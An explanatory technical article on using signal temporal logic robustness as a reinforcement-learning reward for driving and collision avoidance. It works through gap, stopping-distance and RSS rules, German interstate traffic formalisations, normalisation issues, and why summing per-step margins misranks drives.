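# Temporal-logic robustness as a reward for reinforcement learning in driving and collision avoidance

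## Rewards, safety rules and the robustness score

Temporal-logic robustness is a number that measures by how much a trajectory, such as a car's recorded motion over one drive, satisfies or violates a rule. The rule is a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The number is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and a larger magnitude means a wider safety margin or a worse breach. The measure comes from formal verification, where researchers wanted a finer test of circuits and control systems than pass or fail. Since the 2010s, other researchers have used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that produce a controller by trial and error.

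The name "robustness" is unfortunate because engineers usually call a controller robust when it keeps working under disturbances such as sensor noise or a slippery road. The robustness score describes only one trajectory with respect to one formula, so a high score on one drive does not show that the controller would handle a disturbance on the next.

### One car behind another

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) simulates adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another along a single lane and the controller can adjust only the throttle. At each time step the controller receives the *state*, which might be the gap to the car ahead in metres and the speeds of both cars. It then applies an *action*, here some amount of acceleration or braking, and receives a new state. The driver ahead may or may not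 brake, so the same state and action can lead to different next states with different probabilities. The controller follows a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions. A policy may fix one action for each state or give a probability to each possible action.

The *reward* is a number that a program computes at every step, typically from the state and the action. Training does not aim at the largest reward at the next step. It aims at the largest expected *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

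G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a small change in it can have a large effect. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and a collision two seconds ahead carries a penalty of 100. That penalty counts for about 82 in the present return if γ = 0.99, but only about 12 if γ = 0.9. States, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) states its problem in this form, as does most other work in the field.

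A *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the controller follows a certain policy from there on. A Q-value gives the expected return after a particular action in a particular state. These quantities are unknown in advance, so many algorithms train one neural network, the *critic*, to estimate them and a second, the *actor*, to represent the policy. Jagabathula and colleagues use one such algorithm, soft actor-critic. It trains the critic to reduce the difference between its estimate for the present step and the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the actor to favour actions with high estimates, adding a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random so that exploration continues.

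In this procedure, the designers specify what counts as good driving only through the reward, so the policy learns any mistake in the reward.

### Hand-designed rewards

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) divides driving rewards into terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. For the following car a simple reward of this type might be

r = 0.1 × (metres travelled) − 0.05 × |jerk| − 100 × (1 if the cars collide, otherwise 0)

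where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. The weights here are invented, but the shape is ordinary. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of driving through intersections, a collision costs 50 and reaching the goal earns 100, and further terms at every step reward smooth actions and closeness to the destination. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arrival, takes away 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and adds a small reward for progress and a penalty for jerk. Leaving the road also costs 15, exactly as much as hitting the pedestrian. Perhaps the designers meant that equivalence and perhaps they did not; a reward with weights always contains such exchange rates, whether or not anyone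 chose them on purpose.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) defines the collision term as a weight times an indicator that equals 1 if a collision happens and 0 otherwise. The term is therefore 0 until impact, whether the gap is thirty metres or thirty centimetres. Under the invented reward above, a car that drives at 21 metres per second and closes in on its leader earns slightly more at each step than one that hangs back at 20, as long as it doesn't crash. The critic can eventually learn to assign lower values to states shortly before a crash, but only once the training data contain enough crashes. On a drive without a crash, the term carries no information about how near the car came to one.

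Engineers have remedies for this problem. One is a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the reward terms used with the driving simulator CARLA. This is a dense reward because it arrives at every step, while a sparse reward arrives only on rare events. But the bonus is the same whether the car is thirty metres from an obstacle or thirty centimetres. Another remedy scales the penalty with the speed at impact, which *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a justifiable basis for the size of the penalty. This distinguishes minor collisions from severe ones, but only after a collision has happened.

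Some rewards include terms that react before a collision. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* combines a collision indicator with a risk term based on time headway, the gap divided by the speed of the car behind. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by several factors, including speed, comfort and time to collision (the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current motion). Most of these factors range from 0.1 to 1, and comfort never falls below 0.5, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress without making it negative. Further penalties apply when the time to collision is nearly critical. *Balancing Progress and Safety* finds only a few studies with near-miss, headway or time-to-collision terms and describes the sparse penalty at collision as the common choice.

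So a hand-designed penalty can respond to danger before a crash, but it has no fixed relation to a stated rule. The engineer chooses the shape and weight of each term, and nothing in the reward records which behaviour counts as acceptable. The 2024 review found that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, both safety standards, defines safety in a form that a reward function could use. The tests reported later show how such penalties perform in direct comparison.

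### Signal Temporal Logic

The alternative is to start from the safety rule. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced Signal Temporal Logic (STL) for stating rules about quantities that vary continuously over time, so that they could check simulator output automatically. A *monitor* is a program that evaluates a formula on a running or recorded trajectory.

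The smallest part of an STL formula is a *predicate*, an inequality on the current state of the form f(x) ≥ 0. For example, "the gap is at least 10 metres" becomes gap − 10 ≥ 0. The value of f(x) at one moment is the *margin*, measured in the predicate's own units, here metres. Larger formulas combine predicates using the connectives "not", "and" and "or" and three temporal operators. "Always" requires a formula to hold at every moment of a time interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to hold at some moment in the interval and φ to hold up to then. "Until" is the only temporal operator needed, because "eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ".

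The interval is measured from the moment of evaluation, so "eventually within 3 seconds" evaluated at second 40 covers seconds 40 to 43. Because operators can be nested, the logic can express rules with a trigger and a deadline. In a later article, Maler and Nickovic give the example of a signal that must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger fires, the signal must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. A similar driving rule would require the gap to return to a safe length within a few seconds after another car cuts in, and to stay there for a while.

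Kapoor and colleagues use a fragment of STL without time bounds. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, designed Truncated Linear Temporal Logic, partly because they thought compulsory time bounds a nuisance. A robot that must put a beer in the fridge needs to open the door first, but it doesn't matter whether that takes four seconds or six, and a badly chosen bound could make the task impossible for the hardware. Time bounds are less of a nuisance in driving rules, which often forbid late reactions.

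### From a verdict to a score

In its original semantics, an STL formula is either true or false of a trajectory. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) shows the limitation of this with the inequality x ≤ c. A value just above c violates the inequality in the same way as one far above it, and values just below and far below c are likewise treated alike. A reward of 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" would have the same problem, and would be hardly better than the collision indicator.

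Fainekos and Pappas (2009) introduced the idea of replacing the verdict with a distance in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, using a closely related language, Metric Temporal Logic. They compare two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One obeys it comfortably, but the other obeys it so narrowly that a little bounded noise is enough to break the rule. The *robustness degree* of a signal captures this difference. It is the signal's distance from the edge of the set of all signals that satisfy the rule, with a positive sign inside the set and a negative sign outside. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between their values at any one time.

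This definition is clean but impractical, because in general nobody can write down the set of all satisfying signals. Fainekos and Pappas therefore give a second definition that works directly on the formula, starting from its smallest parts. Donzé and Maler restate it for STL, and most later work on rewards uses their version. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and I stands for the time interval, counted from the present moment t.

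| Formula | Holds at t when | Robustness at t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the inequality is true of the state at t | the margin, f(x) |
| not φ | φ fails | the robustness of φ with its sign changed |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
| always φ, over I | φ holds at every moment of I | the smallest value of φ over I |
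| eventually φ, over I | φ holds at some moment of I | the largest value of φ over I |
| φ until ψ, over I | ψ holds at some moment t′ of I, and φ holds from t up to t′ | the largest value, over all t′ in I, of the smaller of two numbers: ψ at t′, and the lowest value of φ before t′ |

The robustness score of a conjunction is the minimum of its parts' scores because the conjunction fails as soon as one part fails. "Always" is in effect a long conjunction over moments, and "eventually" a long disjunction. The drawback of the minimum is that changes in all the other parts don't affect the score, a problem large enough to need separate treatment.

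Fainekos and Pappas score a predicate f ≥ 0 by the distance of the state from the boundary of the permitted region, whereas Donzé and Maler use the value of f. For the predicate gap − 10 ≥ 0, the two scores agree if the gap is one of the state variables and distance is measured in metres. If an engineer rewrites the predicate as 2 × gap − 20 ≥ 0, the condition holds in the same cases, but Donzé and Maler's score doubles. Under their definition, a formula's robustness, and any reward built from it, therefore depends partly on how the engineer writes the inequalities.

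### The ten-metre rule, worked through

Let the rule be "the gap is always at least 10 metres", and let the car record four gaps.

| Step | Gap (m) | Margin (m) | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the margins, so the robustness of the drive is 2. If the third gap were 7 metres instead of 12, the robustness would be −3, and if it were half a metre, the robustness would be −9.5. The collision penalty is 0 in all three drives. A *robustness reward*, which is a reward computed from the robustness of a formula, is attractive because it ranks drives that a collision penalty scores equally, and it does so by a rule that a person can read.

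On the same four gaps, the rule "eventually the gap is at least 20 metres" has margins of 10, −2, −8 and −5, and its robustness is the maximum, 10. Nested operators are scored the same way. The rule "always, within one step, eventually the gap is at least 14 metres" permits a short dip but not a long one. Its margins are 16, 4, −2 and 1. At each step, "eventually" takes the larger of the current margin and the next. The last step has no next margin, so it keeps its own, and the results are 16, 4, 1 and 1. "Always" then takes the smallest of these, so the robustness is 1 and the rule holds even though one margin is negative.

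For "until", suppose that the car must keep the 10-metre gap until its speed has fallen to 15 metres per second, and that its speeds are 20, 18, 16 and 14. The speed margins are −5, −3, −1 and 1, so only the fourth step meets the speed condition. The speed margin there is 1 and the lowest gap margin before it is 2, so the robustness is the smaller of the two, 1. The speed margin is in metres per second and the gap margin is in metres, but taking the minimum ignores the units. That is harmless in a toy example but can cause problems in a real reward.

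Li and colleagues used the robustness of a formula as the reward for reinforcement learning in robots with continuous states and actions. The designer writes the formula, and the reward function is derived from it mechanically. However, the learning algorithm requires a number at each step, while the score of 2 in the table of gaps covers all four steps together and depends on the history of the drive.

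### What the sign guarantees

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is above zero and violates it if its robustness is below zero. Fainekos and Pappas prove this for every formula of their logic. They also prove that if the robustness is 2, every other trajectory that stays less than 2 away from the first at each moment also satisfies the formula. In the gap example, all four gaps could be off by 1.9 metres in either direction and the rule would still hold. Donzé and Maler guarantee that changing each predicate's value by less than the size of the robustness doesn't affect whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

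A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether a formula is satisfied. Fainekos and Pappas point out that a point on the boundary of the permitted region has distance zero whether or not the region includes its boundary. Kapoor and colleagues count zero as satisfied, and Donzé and Maler likewise treat its sign as positive. That is the natural reading for "gap at least 10", but it cannot be right for every formula, because when a formula has robustness zero, so does its negation, and they cannot both be true. Measured signals rarely give a robustness of exactly zero, but a program that computes a satisfaction rate still needs a convention for it.

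The size of the robustness score is less reliable than its sign. The recursive calculation can give a value closer to zero than the true distance, usually because the formula contains an "or" or an "eventually". Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0, with the rule that it must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 before it broke the rule. The calculation gives 1, because it scores each range separately and takes the larger result. This error is on the safe side, since it understates how far the signal can move. There is no error when a trajectory satisfies a formula that combines its predicates using only "and" and "always", so the 2 metres in the gap example are exact.

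The guarantee for a recorded trajectory covers only the sampled moments. With one reading per second, the gap in the example could in principle have dropped below 10 metres after the third reading and recovered by the fourth. Fainekos and Pappas show that the result also holds in continuous time if the dynamics keep the signal within the robustness margin of its samples and the sampling is fine enough for the time bounds in the formula. For cars, the condition on the dynamics amounts to a bound on how fast the gap can change.

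Donzé and Maler noticed that the score also misses differences in timing. Under "eventually", a signal that is positive for most of the interval scores the same as one with a single short spike of equal height, and so does a signal that reaches that height only just before the deadline. They call the measure in the table *space robustness* and define a separate *time robustness*, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed. Driving rewards mostly use space robustness, which is what "robustness" alone means from here on.

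The guarantee links the score precisely to robustness in the engineer's usual sense. Suppose a separate analysis has shown that disturbances of a certain strength never push the car's trajectory more than 1.5 metres from the undisturbed one. If the undisturbed drive has a robustness of 2, then all the disturbed drives keep the rule too. Fainekos and Pappas describe this use. But the 1.5-metre bound has to come from knowledge of the car, its controller and its surroundings, not from the score alone, and it is seldom available when a neural network is in control and the driver ahead is unpredictable.

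### Potential-based shaping

One more tool from reinforcement learning recurs in work on robustness rewards. Designers often add a supplementary reward to speed up learning, a practice known as shaping, and a careless supplement can change what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of supplement that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, the *potential*, and for each move from a state s to the next state s′ add

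F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Under standard conditions, any policy that is best with the supplement is also best without it. Ng and colleagues show moreover that no other kind of supplement based on transitions between states has this property in general, without further assumptions about the task.

The margin of the ten-metre rule can serve as the potential Φ because it depends only on the current state. With γ = 0.99, the moves from 30 to 18 metres, from 18 to 12 and from 12 to 15 give shaping rewards of −12.08, −6.02 and +2.95. The car is thus penalised for closing in and rewarded for dropping back at every step, long before any crash. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that, for Q-learning, shaping with a potential has the same effect as raising the initial Q-values by Φ. He also warns that a poorly chosen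 potential can slow learning.

If the ordinary reward includes progress and comfort but too small a penalty for collisions, the best policy may be reckless. Potential-based shaping with a safety margin is guaranteed to leave that policy optimal. A designer who wants the rule to change which driving is optimal has to put it into the reward in some other form.

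## Writing a driving rule that yields a safety margin

The ten-metre rule has a margin, but it is a poor rule for driving because ten metres is generous in a car park and far too little on a motorway. Traffic law doesn't give a number to use instead. German law, as translated in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) notes that the law refers to "maintaining safe distance", while a car's behaviour is described by positions, velocities and accelerations. The designer has to write a predicate that defines safe distance in terms of these quantities, and the choice of predicate determines what the margin measures.

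### Gap, time to collision and headway

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 30 metres behind another travelling at 25. The rule "gap at least 10 metres" gives a margin of 20 metres. If the lead car slows to 20 metres per second, the margin at the same gap is still 20 metres, although the situation is more dangerous.

Time to collision takes the closing speed into account. A 30-metre gap that closes at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 6 seconds, so a rule that requires at least 2 seconds has a margin of 4 seconds. The margin falls to 1 second if the lead car slows to 20 metres per second, which raises the closing speed to 10. But time to collision assumes constant speeds. If two cars drive 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second, it has no value because the gap isn't closing, yet the second car will hit the first if the first brakes hard. Dividing by the closing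 speed also produces very large values when the speeds are nearly equal. Writing the predicate as gap − 2 × closing speed ≥ 0 avoids the division and gives the same result whenever the gap is closing, but the margin is then in metres and has different values.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* applies a rule of at least three seconds of time headway and finds that drivers fall short of it by around 10% on average. At 30 metres per second, the rule requires a gap of 90 metres, whatever the lead car is doing. Placeholder values in headway data can also distort the score. The simulated highway trace in *Towards formalization and monitoring of microscopic traffic parameters using temporal logic* (2021) has negative headways wherever the vehicle had no car in front of it. A monitor that treated these values as real headways would report the worst violations on an empty road.

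### The stopping-distance margin

The legal wording can be turned into a formula almost directly. Suppose the lead car, at speed v_lead, brakes as hard as it can, at rate b_lead, until it stands still. It covers v_lead² / (2 b_lead) on the way. The follower, at speed v, keeps going for its reaction time t and covers v t, then brakes at rate b and covers another v² / (2b). It stops behind the lead car if the gap exceeds the difference between the two distances:

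d_safe = v t + v² / (2b) − v_lead² / (2 b_lead)

The predicate is gap − d_safe ≥ 0, where the left-hand side is the margin. Suppose both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower reacts in 0.3 seconds. If the follower is travelling at 30 metres per second and the lead car at 25, d_safe is 9 + 56.25 − 39.06 = 26.2 metres, so a 30-metre gap has a margin of +3.8 metres. If the lead car slows to 20 metres per second, d_safe grows to 40.25 metres and the same gap has a margin of about −10.3 metres, although at constant speeds the cars would still be 3 seconds from contact.

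In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues use this formula and also assume that the vehicle in front can brake harder than the one behind. They need this assumption because the formula compares only where the cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. For example, if a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 10 m/s² and a lead car at 20 m/s brakes at only 4 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 4 metres, but the follower closes in by 13.6 metres before it has slowed to the lead car's speed. The formula cannot miss a collision in this way if the lead car brakes at least as hard as the follower.

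### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Its distance rule is stricter about the reaction time, in which the follower may be accelerating at some maximum rate a rather than holding its speed. It then brakes at no more than a guaranteed minimum rate b_min, while the lead car brakes at the maximum rate b_max:

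d_RSS = v t + ½ a t² + (v + a t)² / (2 b_min) − v_lead² / (2 b_max)

with 0 in place of any negative result. With a = 4.5 and the other values as before, the follower needs 31.6 metres instead of 26.2, so the 30-metre gap that satisfied the simpler rule now breaks this one.

| Predicate | 30 m gap, speeds 30 and 25 | 30 m gap, speeds 30 and 20 | 5 m gap, both at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap at least 10 m | +20 m | +20 m | −5 m |
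| time to collision at least 2 s | +4 s | +1 s | undefined |
| headway at least 3 s | −2 s | −2 s | −2.8 s |
| stopping distance | +3.8 m | −10.3 m | −4 m |
| RSS distance | −1.6 m | −15.6 m | −9.4 m |

The rule's parameters matter as much as its form. If the designer can count on the follower to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the RSS distance in the first column rises from 31.6 to 93 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) observes that a very long distance is safe but not very useful, because it worsens traffic flow and annoys other drivers.

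RSS is attractive because its guarantee is a theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that, for two cars travelling in the same direction, the rules leave enough distance to stop before colliding. The theorem assumes that the following car starts its *proper response* whenever the distance becomes unsafe, and it applies to real cars only as far as its assumptions about reaction times and braking rates hold.

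Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, encode this response in STL. Their formula applies when the distances to another vehicle are unsafe both lengthwise and sideways, rather than requiring the car to keep the RSS distance at all times. If the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, the car must not exceed a maximum acceleration during the reaction time, and afterwards it must brake at no less than the minimum rate. Both requirements end as soon as either distance is safe again. Similar requirements apply to sideways motion.

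Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the encoding on 1,000 random ten-second simulations of a three-lane highway with two other vehicles. A plain rule, which forbids coming within fixed distances of another vehicle, failed in 594 of them, and the RSS formula failed in 229. In 384 simulations only the plain rule failed, and in 19 only the RSS formula did. The researchers want to find faults in a controller, so they discard the 384 as uninteresting because the car under test had responded properly by the RSS rules. These cases are more of a concern for a reward designer, because a policy trained on the RSS formula alone would have earned a positive score in all of them, however close the vehicles came.

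The breakdown of the 229 violations is more useful than the ratio of 594 to 229, because the 594 depends on the fixed distances. The lengthwise distance was the most negative predicate in only 2 cases, lengthwise acceleration or braking in 69, and a sideways quantity in the other 158. The robustness of the full RSS formula is therefore usually not a distance in metres.

A formula needs checking by hand before anyone trains on it, as two details of this study show. As printed, the plain rule is violated only if the car is too close to both other vehicles at once, which is probably a mistake. The parameter table also sets maximum braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and minimum braking at 4, so the lead car brakes less hard than the car behind it, and comparing stopping points is unsafe in that case. Hekmatnejad and colleagues warn that they chose their test values for demonstration. Testing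 the formula on a few made-up trajectories, each known to satisfy or violate the rule, would expose both problems.

### The German interstate rules

A traffic rule based on a distance predicate must also state when the distance applies. Maierhofer and colleagues worked out such conditions for German interstates. They collected the legal sources, including court decisions, restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check, defined the predicates, and then combined them into formulas. The rules cover safe distance, unnecessary braking, speed limits, driving so slowly as to impede traffic, stopping, driving faster than the traffic to the left, U-turns and reversing, the emergency lane in a traffic jam, and making room for vehicles joining from a ramp.

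The safe-distance rule, which they label R_G1, reads as follows when written out in words:

always: if the other vehicle is in the same lane, and is in front, and did not begin to cut in within the last 3 seconds, then the gap exceeds d_safe

The condition about cutting in needs two past-time operators. "Once" means that a condition held at some moment in a past interval, and "previously" means that it held in the state just before the present one. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the lane of the car behind, and is heading towards that lane. The cut-in begins when this is true now and was not true in the previous state. If a cut-in began within the last 3 seconds, the rule suspends the distance requirement for that vehicle.

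For example, a car at 25 metres per second cuts in at second 40, only 15 metres ahead of a car doing 30. The margin is −11.2 metres, but the driver behind did nothing wrong and R_G1 still holds. The driver behind brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared for two seconds and then holds 25 metres per second. The gap shrinks to 10 metres, while the required distance falls to 7.5. When the exception expires after second 43, the margin is +2.5 metres, so R_G1 has held throughout. The rule against unnecessary braking normally forbids braking harder than 2 metres per second squared when no vehicle is ahead, or braking that much harder than the vehicle in front. It makes an exception when the safe distance is violated, so the driver satisfies both rules here.

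For 3 seconds after a vehicle cuts in, the exception in R_G1 permits any gap to it, even half a metre, so a reward built on R_G1 alone would not penalise a small gap at one of the most dangerous moments on a motorway. A designer can add a second requirement without the exception, such as a gap of at least 2 metres at all times.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. Only 62.92% complied with R_G1, and 36.56% complied with all the rules tested. They assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is very quick for a human, and a longer one would have lowered compliance with R_G1 further. The rules have nevertheless become a common starting point. For example, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) train on R_G1 and two other interstate rules with highway data in *Predictive Traffic Rule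 Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*.

### Conditions that are only true or false

Maierhofer and colleagues write their rules in Metric Temporal Logic over true-or-false predicates, so the monitor outputs whether a rule is satisfied but not by what margin. Replacing the safe-distance predicate with gap − d_safe gives a margin for the distance. The predicates "in the same lane" and "began to cut in" are still true or false, and they affect the score more than one might expect.

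"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −φ and ψ. Suppose the designer scores "in the same lane" by the sideways overlap in metres, the lead car overlaps the lane by 0.2 metres, and the distance margin is −10.3. If the other conditions in φ have larger margins, the robustness is the larger of −0.2 and −10.3, which is −0.2. This is correct by definition, since a shift of 0.2 metres would stop the rule from applying, but it is a bad reward because it scores a serious shortfall in distance as a trivial one.

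The alternative is to treat the conditions as purely logical, assigning +∞ to "true" and −∞ to "false". The rule's score then equals the distance margin when the conditions hold and +∞ when they don't. For a learning algorithm, the +∞ has to be replaced with a finite number.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) propose a third option in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*. They object that designers tune predicate margins by hand and ignore how vehicles move. Their method samples many possible trajectories for the car over a short horizon and measures how often, on average, the predicate keeps its current truth value. It rescales this share to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest shares found in data, and makes the result negative if the predicate is currently false. For example, if the lowest and highest shares are 40% and 100%, and "in the same lane" is true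 now and stays true in 80% of the samples, the margin is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67.

The method puts every predicate on the same scale, including those with no natural distance. But the 80% is a share of manoeuvres drawn uniformly from a preset range, not an estimate of how likely this driver is to make them. Sampling is also slow, so Lin and colleagues train a regression model to predict the margin from the current state, then correct the prediction if its sign is wrong.

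### Units and normalisation

When a formula joins several predicates with "and", its robustness is the smallest of their margins, and which margin is smallest depends on the units. If a car has 1 metre to spare on distance and is 0.5 metres per second below the speed limit, the robustness is 0.5 and changes with speed. If the program records speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 1.8, so the robustness is 1 and changes with distance. The same driving satisfies the formula in both cases, but a policy also learns from the size of the reward. Because only the smallest margin counts (an effect called dominance, which has its own section), a change of units can remove a requirement from the reward.

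The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical range for that quantity. Huang and colleagues scale the inputs of their neural network this way, using 50 metres for relative positions and 20 metres per second for relative speeds. With these ranges, the distance margin in the example is smaller than the speed margin. If the designer instead uses 50 metres per second for speed, because some German motorways have no speed limit, the speed margin is again the smaller of the two.

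| Scaling | Distance margin | Speed margin | Which sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| metres, metres per second | 1 | 0.5 | speed |
| metres, kilometres per hour | 1 | 1.8 | distance |
| divided by 50 m and 20 m/s | 0.02 | 0.025 | distance |
| divided by 50 m and 50 m/s | 0.02 | 0.01 | speed |

Division therefore removes the units, but the chosen ranges still determine how distance is weighed against speed. Ranges of 50 metres and 20 metres per second make 2.5 metres of distance equivalent to 1 metre per second of speed. The designer should choose that ratio deliberately, ideally by considering which shortfalls are equally bad. If a range is taken from the largest value in a dataset, an outlier can determine the ratio. Huang and colleagues also subtract 15 from each vehicle's speed before dividing, which is harmless for a neural network input, but subtracting a nonzero constant from a margin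 moves its zero and can turn a violation into a pass.

Saturation caps the margin used in the reward. Without a cap, a car 200 metres behind its leader scores better than one 100 metres behind, so the reward encourages the policy to keep falling back. A cap of 10 metres assumes that further distance adds no safety. The strictest cap is zero, which gives no penalty while the formula holds and otherwise a penalty equal to the size of the violation. *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (Halder, Homburger and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of two common choices for a planner, the other being to maximise the robustness. If the margin is the plain gap, a cap at zero means the reward does not fall as the car nears the limit, so the policy gets no early warning. This matters less with the stopping-distance margin, which turns negative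 well before contact. A floor on negative values keeps one extreme value from dominating training, but below the floor the policy has no reason to prefer a smaller violation to a larger one.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, sort violations into bands instead. They argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 kilometres per hour is practically the same as exceeding it by 1, while exceeding it by 10 is far more serious. Bands of unequal width can express this if the designer can say where the boundaries lie. They built the scheme for a planner that compares whole trajectories. If the score were used as a reward, it would be flat within each band and jump at the edges, so it would give a learner little guidance.

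### What the margin leaves out

A margin of −10 metres means that a crash would follow if the lead car braked fully at that moment. It doesn't measure how likely a crash is, because it is the same however often lead cars brake that hard. More than a third of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' data broke the safe-distance rule, but very little such driving ends in a collision.

The margin partly reflects how severe a collision would be. If the lead car has stopped by the time of impact, the follower hits it at a speed of √(2 × b × shortfall), where b is the braking rate. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², a shortfall of 1 metre gives an impact speed of 4 metres per second, and a shortfall of 10.3 metres gives nearly 13. But the margin is the same for a lorry and a motorcycle, and a margin based on the plain gap or the headway doesn't reflect impact speed at all.

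The monitor also treats its measurements as exact. In the stopping-distance example, the margin of +3.8 metres stays positive with an error of almost 3.8 metres in the gap, but it becomes negative if the lead car's true speed is 23.7 metres per second instead of 25. Donzé and Maler's guarantee concerns changes in the predicate's value, so the designer has to work out what sensor error produces such a change. Yang and Deshmukh, in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, propose RSS robustness as an additional reward, but they use a separate logic to check the perception system, for instance when a pedestrian disappears from the detections behind an obstacle.

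Finally, the score covers only the rules that have been formalized. The interstate rules assume a road without intersections, so *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, defines further rules and predicates for junctions. When no vehicle is in front, R_G1 holds whatever the car does, so a car that runs a red light on an empty road gets the rule's highest possible score.

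## Turning a score for a whole drive into a reward at each step

The robustness of 2 in the ten-metre example is a score for all four steps together. Most standard algorithms, including soft actor-critic, need a reward at every step that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This condition is the Markov property. If the reward also depends on earlier states, the critic has to give the same value to situations whose true values differ.

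The robustness of an "always" formula is the minimum of the margins at each step of the drive. Using each step's margin as the reward for that step makes the rewards easy to compute and gives them the Markov property, but the algorithm then maximises the sum of the margins instead of their minimum.

### Why adding the margins fails

Suppose two drives of ten steps each have these margins:

| Drive | Margins | Sum | Robustness under "always" |
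|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine steps at +3, one at −5 | 22 | −5 |
| B | ten steps at +0.5 | 5 | +0.5 |

Only drive B obeys the rule, yet drive A's summed reward is more than four times as large. With discounting at γ = 0.9, drive A's total is still higher, about 11.5 to 3.3, even if the violation comes at the first step, where it has the most weight. A policy trained on the sum can make up for one dangerous moment by staying far back for the rest of the trip.

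Capping the margin at zero, as some planners do, puts these two drives in the right order, because every drive that keeps the rule scores 0 and every other drive scores less. However, drive B scores the same as a drive with a steady 5 metres to spare. A drive with a single violation of 5 metres also gets a higher capped sum than one with six violations of 1 metre, but a lower robustness.

Under "eventually", the sum errs in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of "eventually the gap is at least 20 metres", the robustness was 10, but the margins of 10, −2, −8 and −5 add up to −5.

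### Why the current state is not enough

The right action can also depend on what happened before. Suppose a rule gives the car 3 seconds to restore a safe gap after another vehicle cuts in. Gentle braking is enough half a second after the cut-in but may not be after 2.5 seconds, even if the gap and both speeds are the same. A policy that receives only the gap and the speeds cannot adjust its braking to the time left.

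*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with a robot at position 2 that must get beyond position 3 at some time before a deadline. One step before the deadline, the robot has to head straight for the target, but at the start it can move away first and still arrive in time. The paper adds that the robustness of a rule covering T steps can't be computed until all T steps are over, so Q-learning has no immediate reward to learn from.

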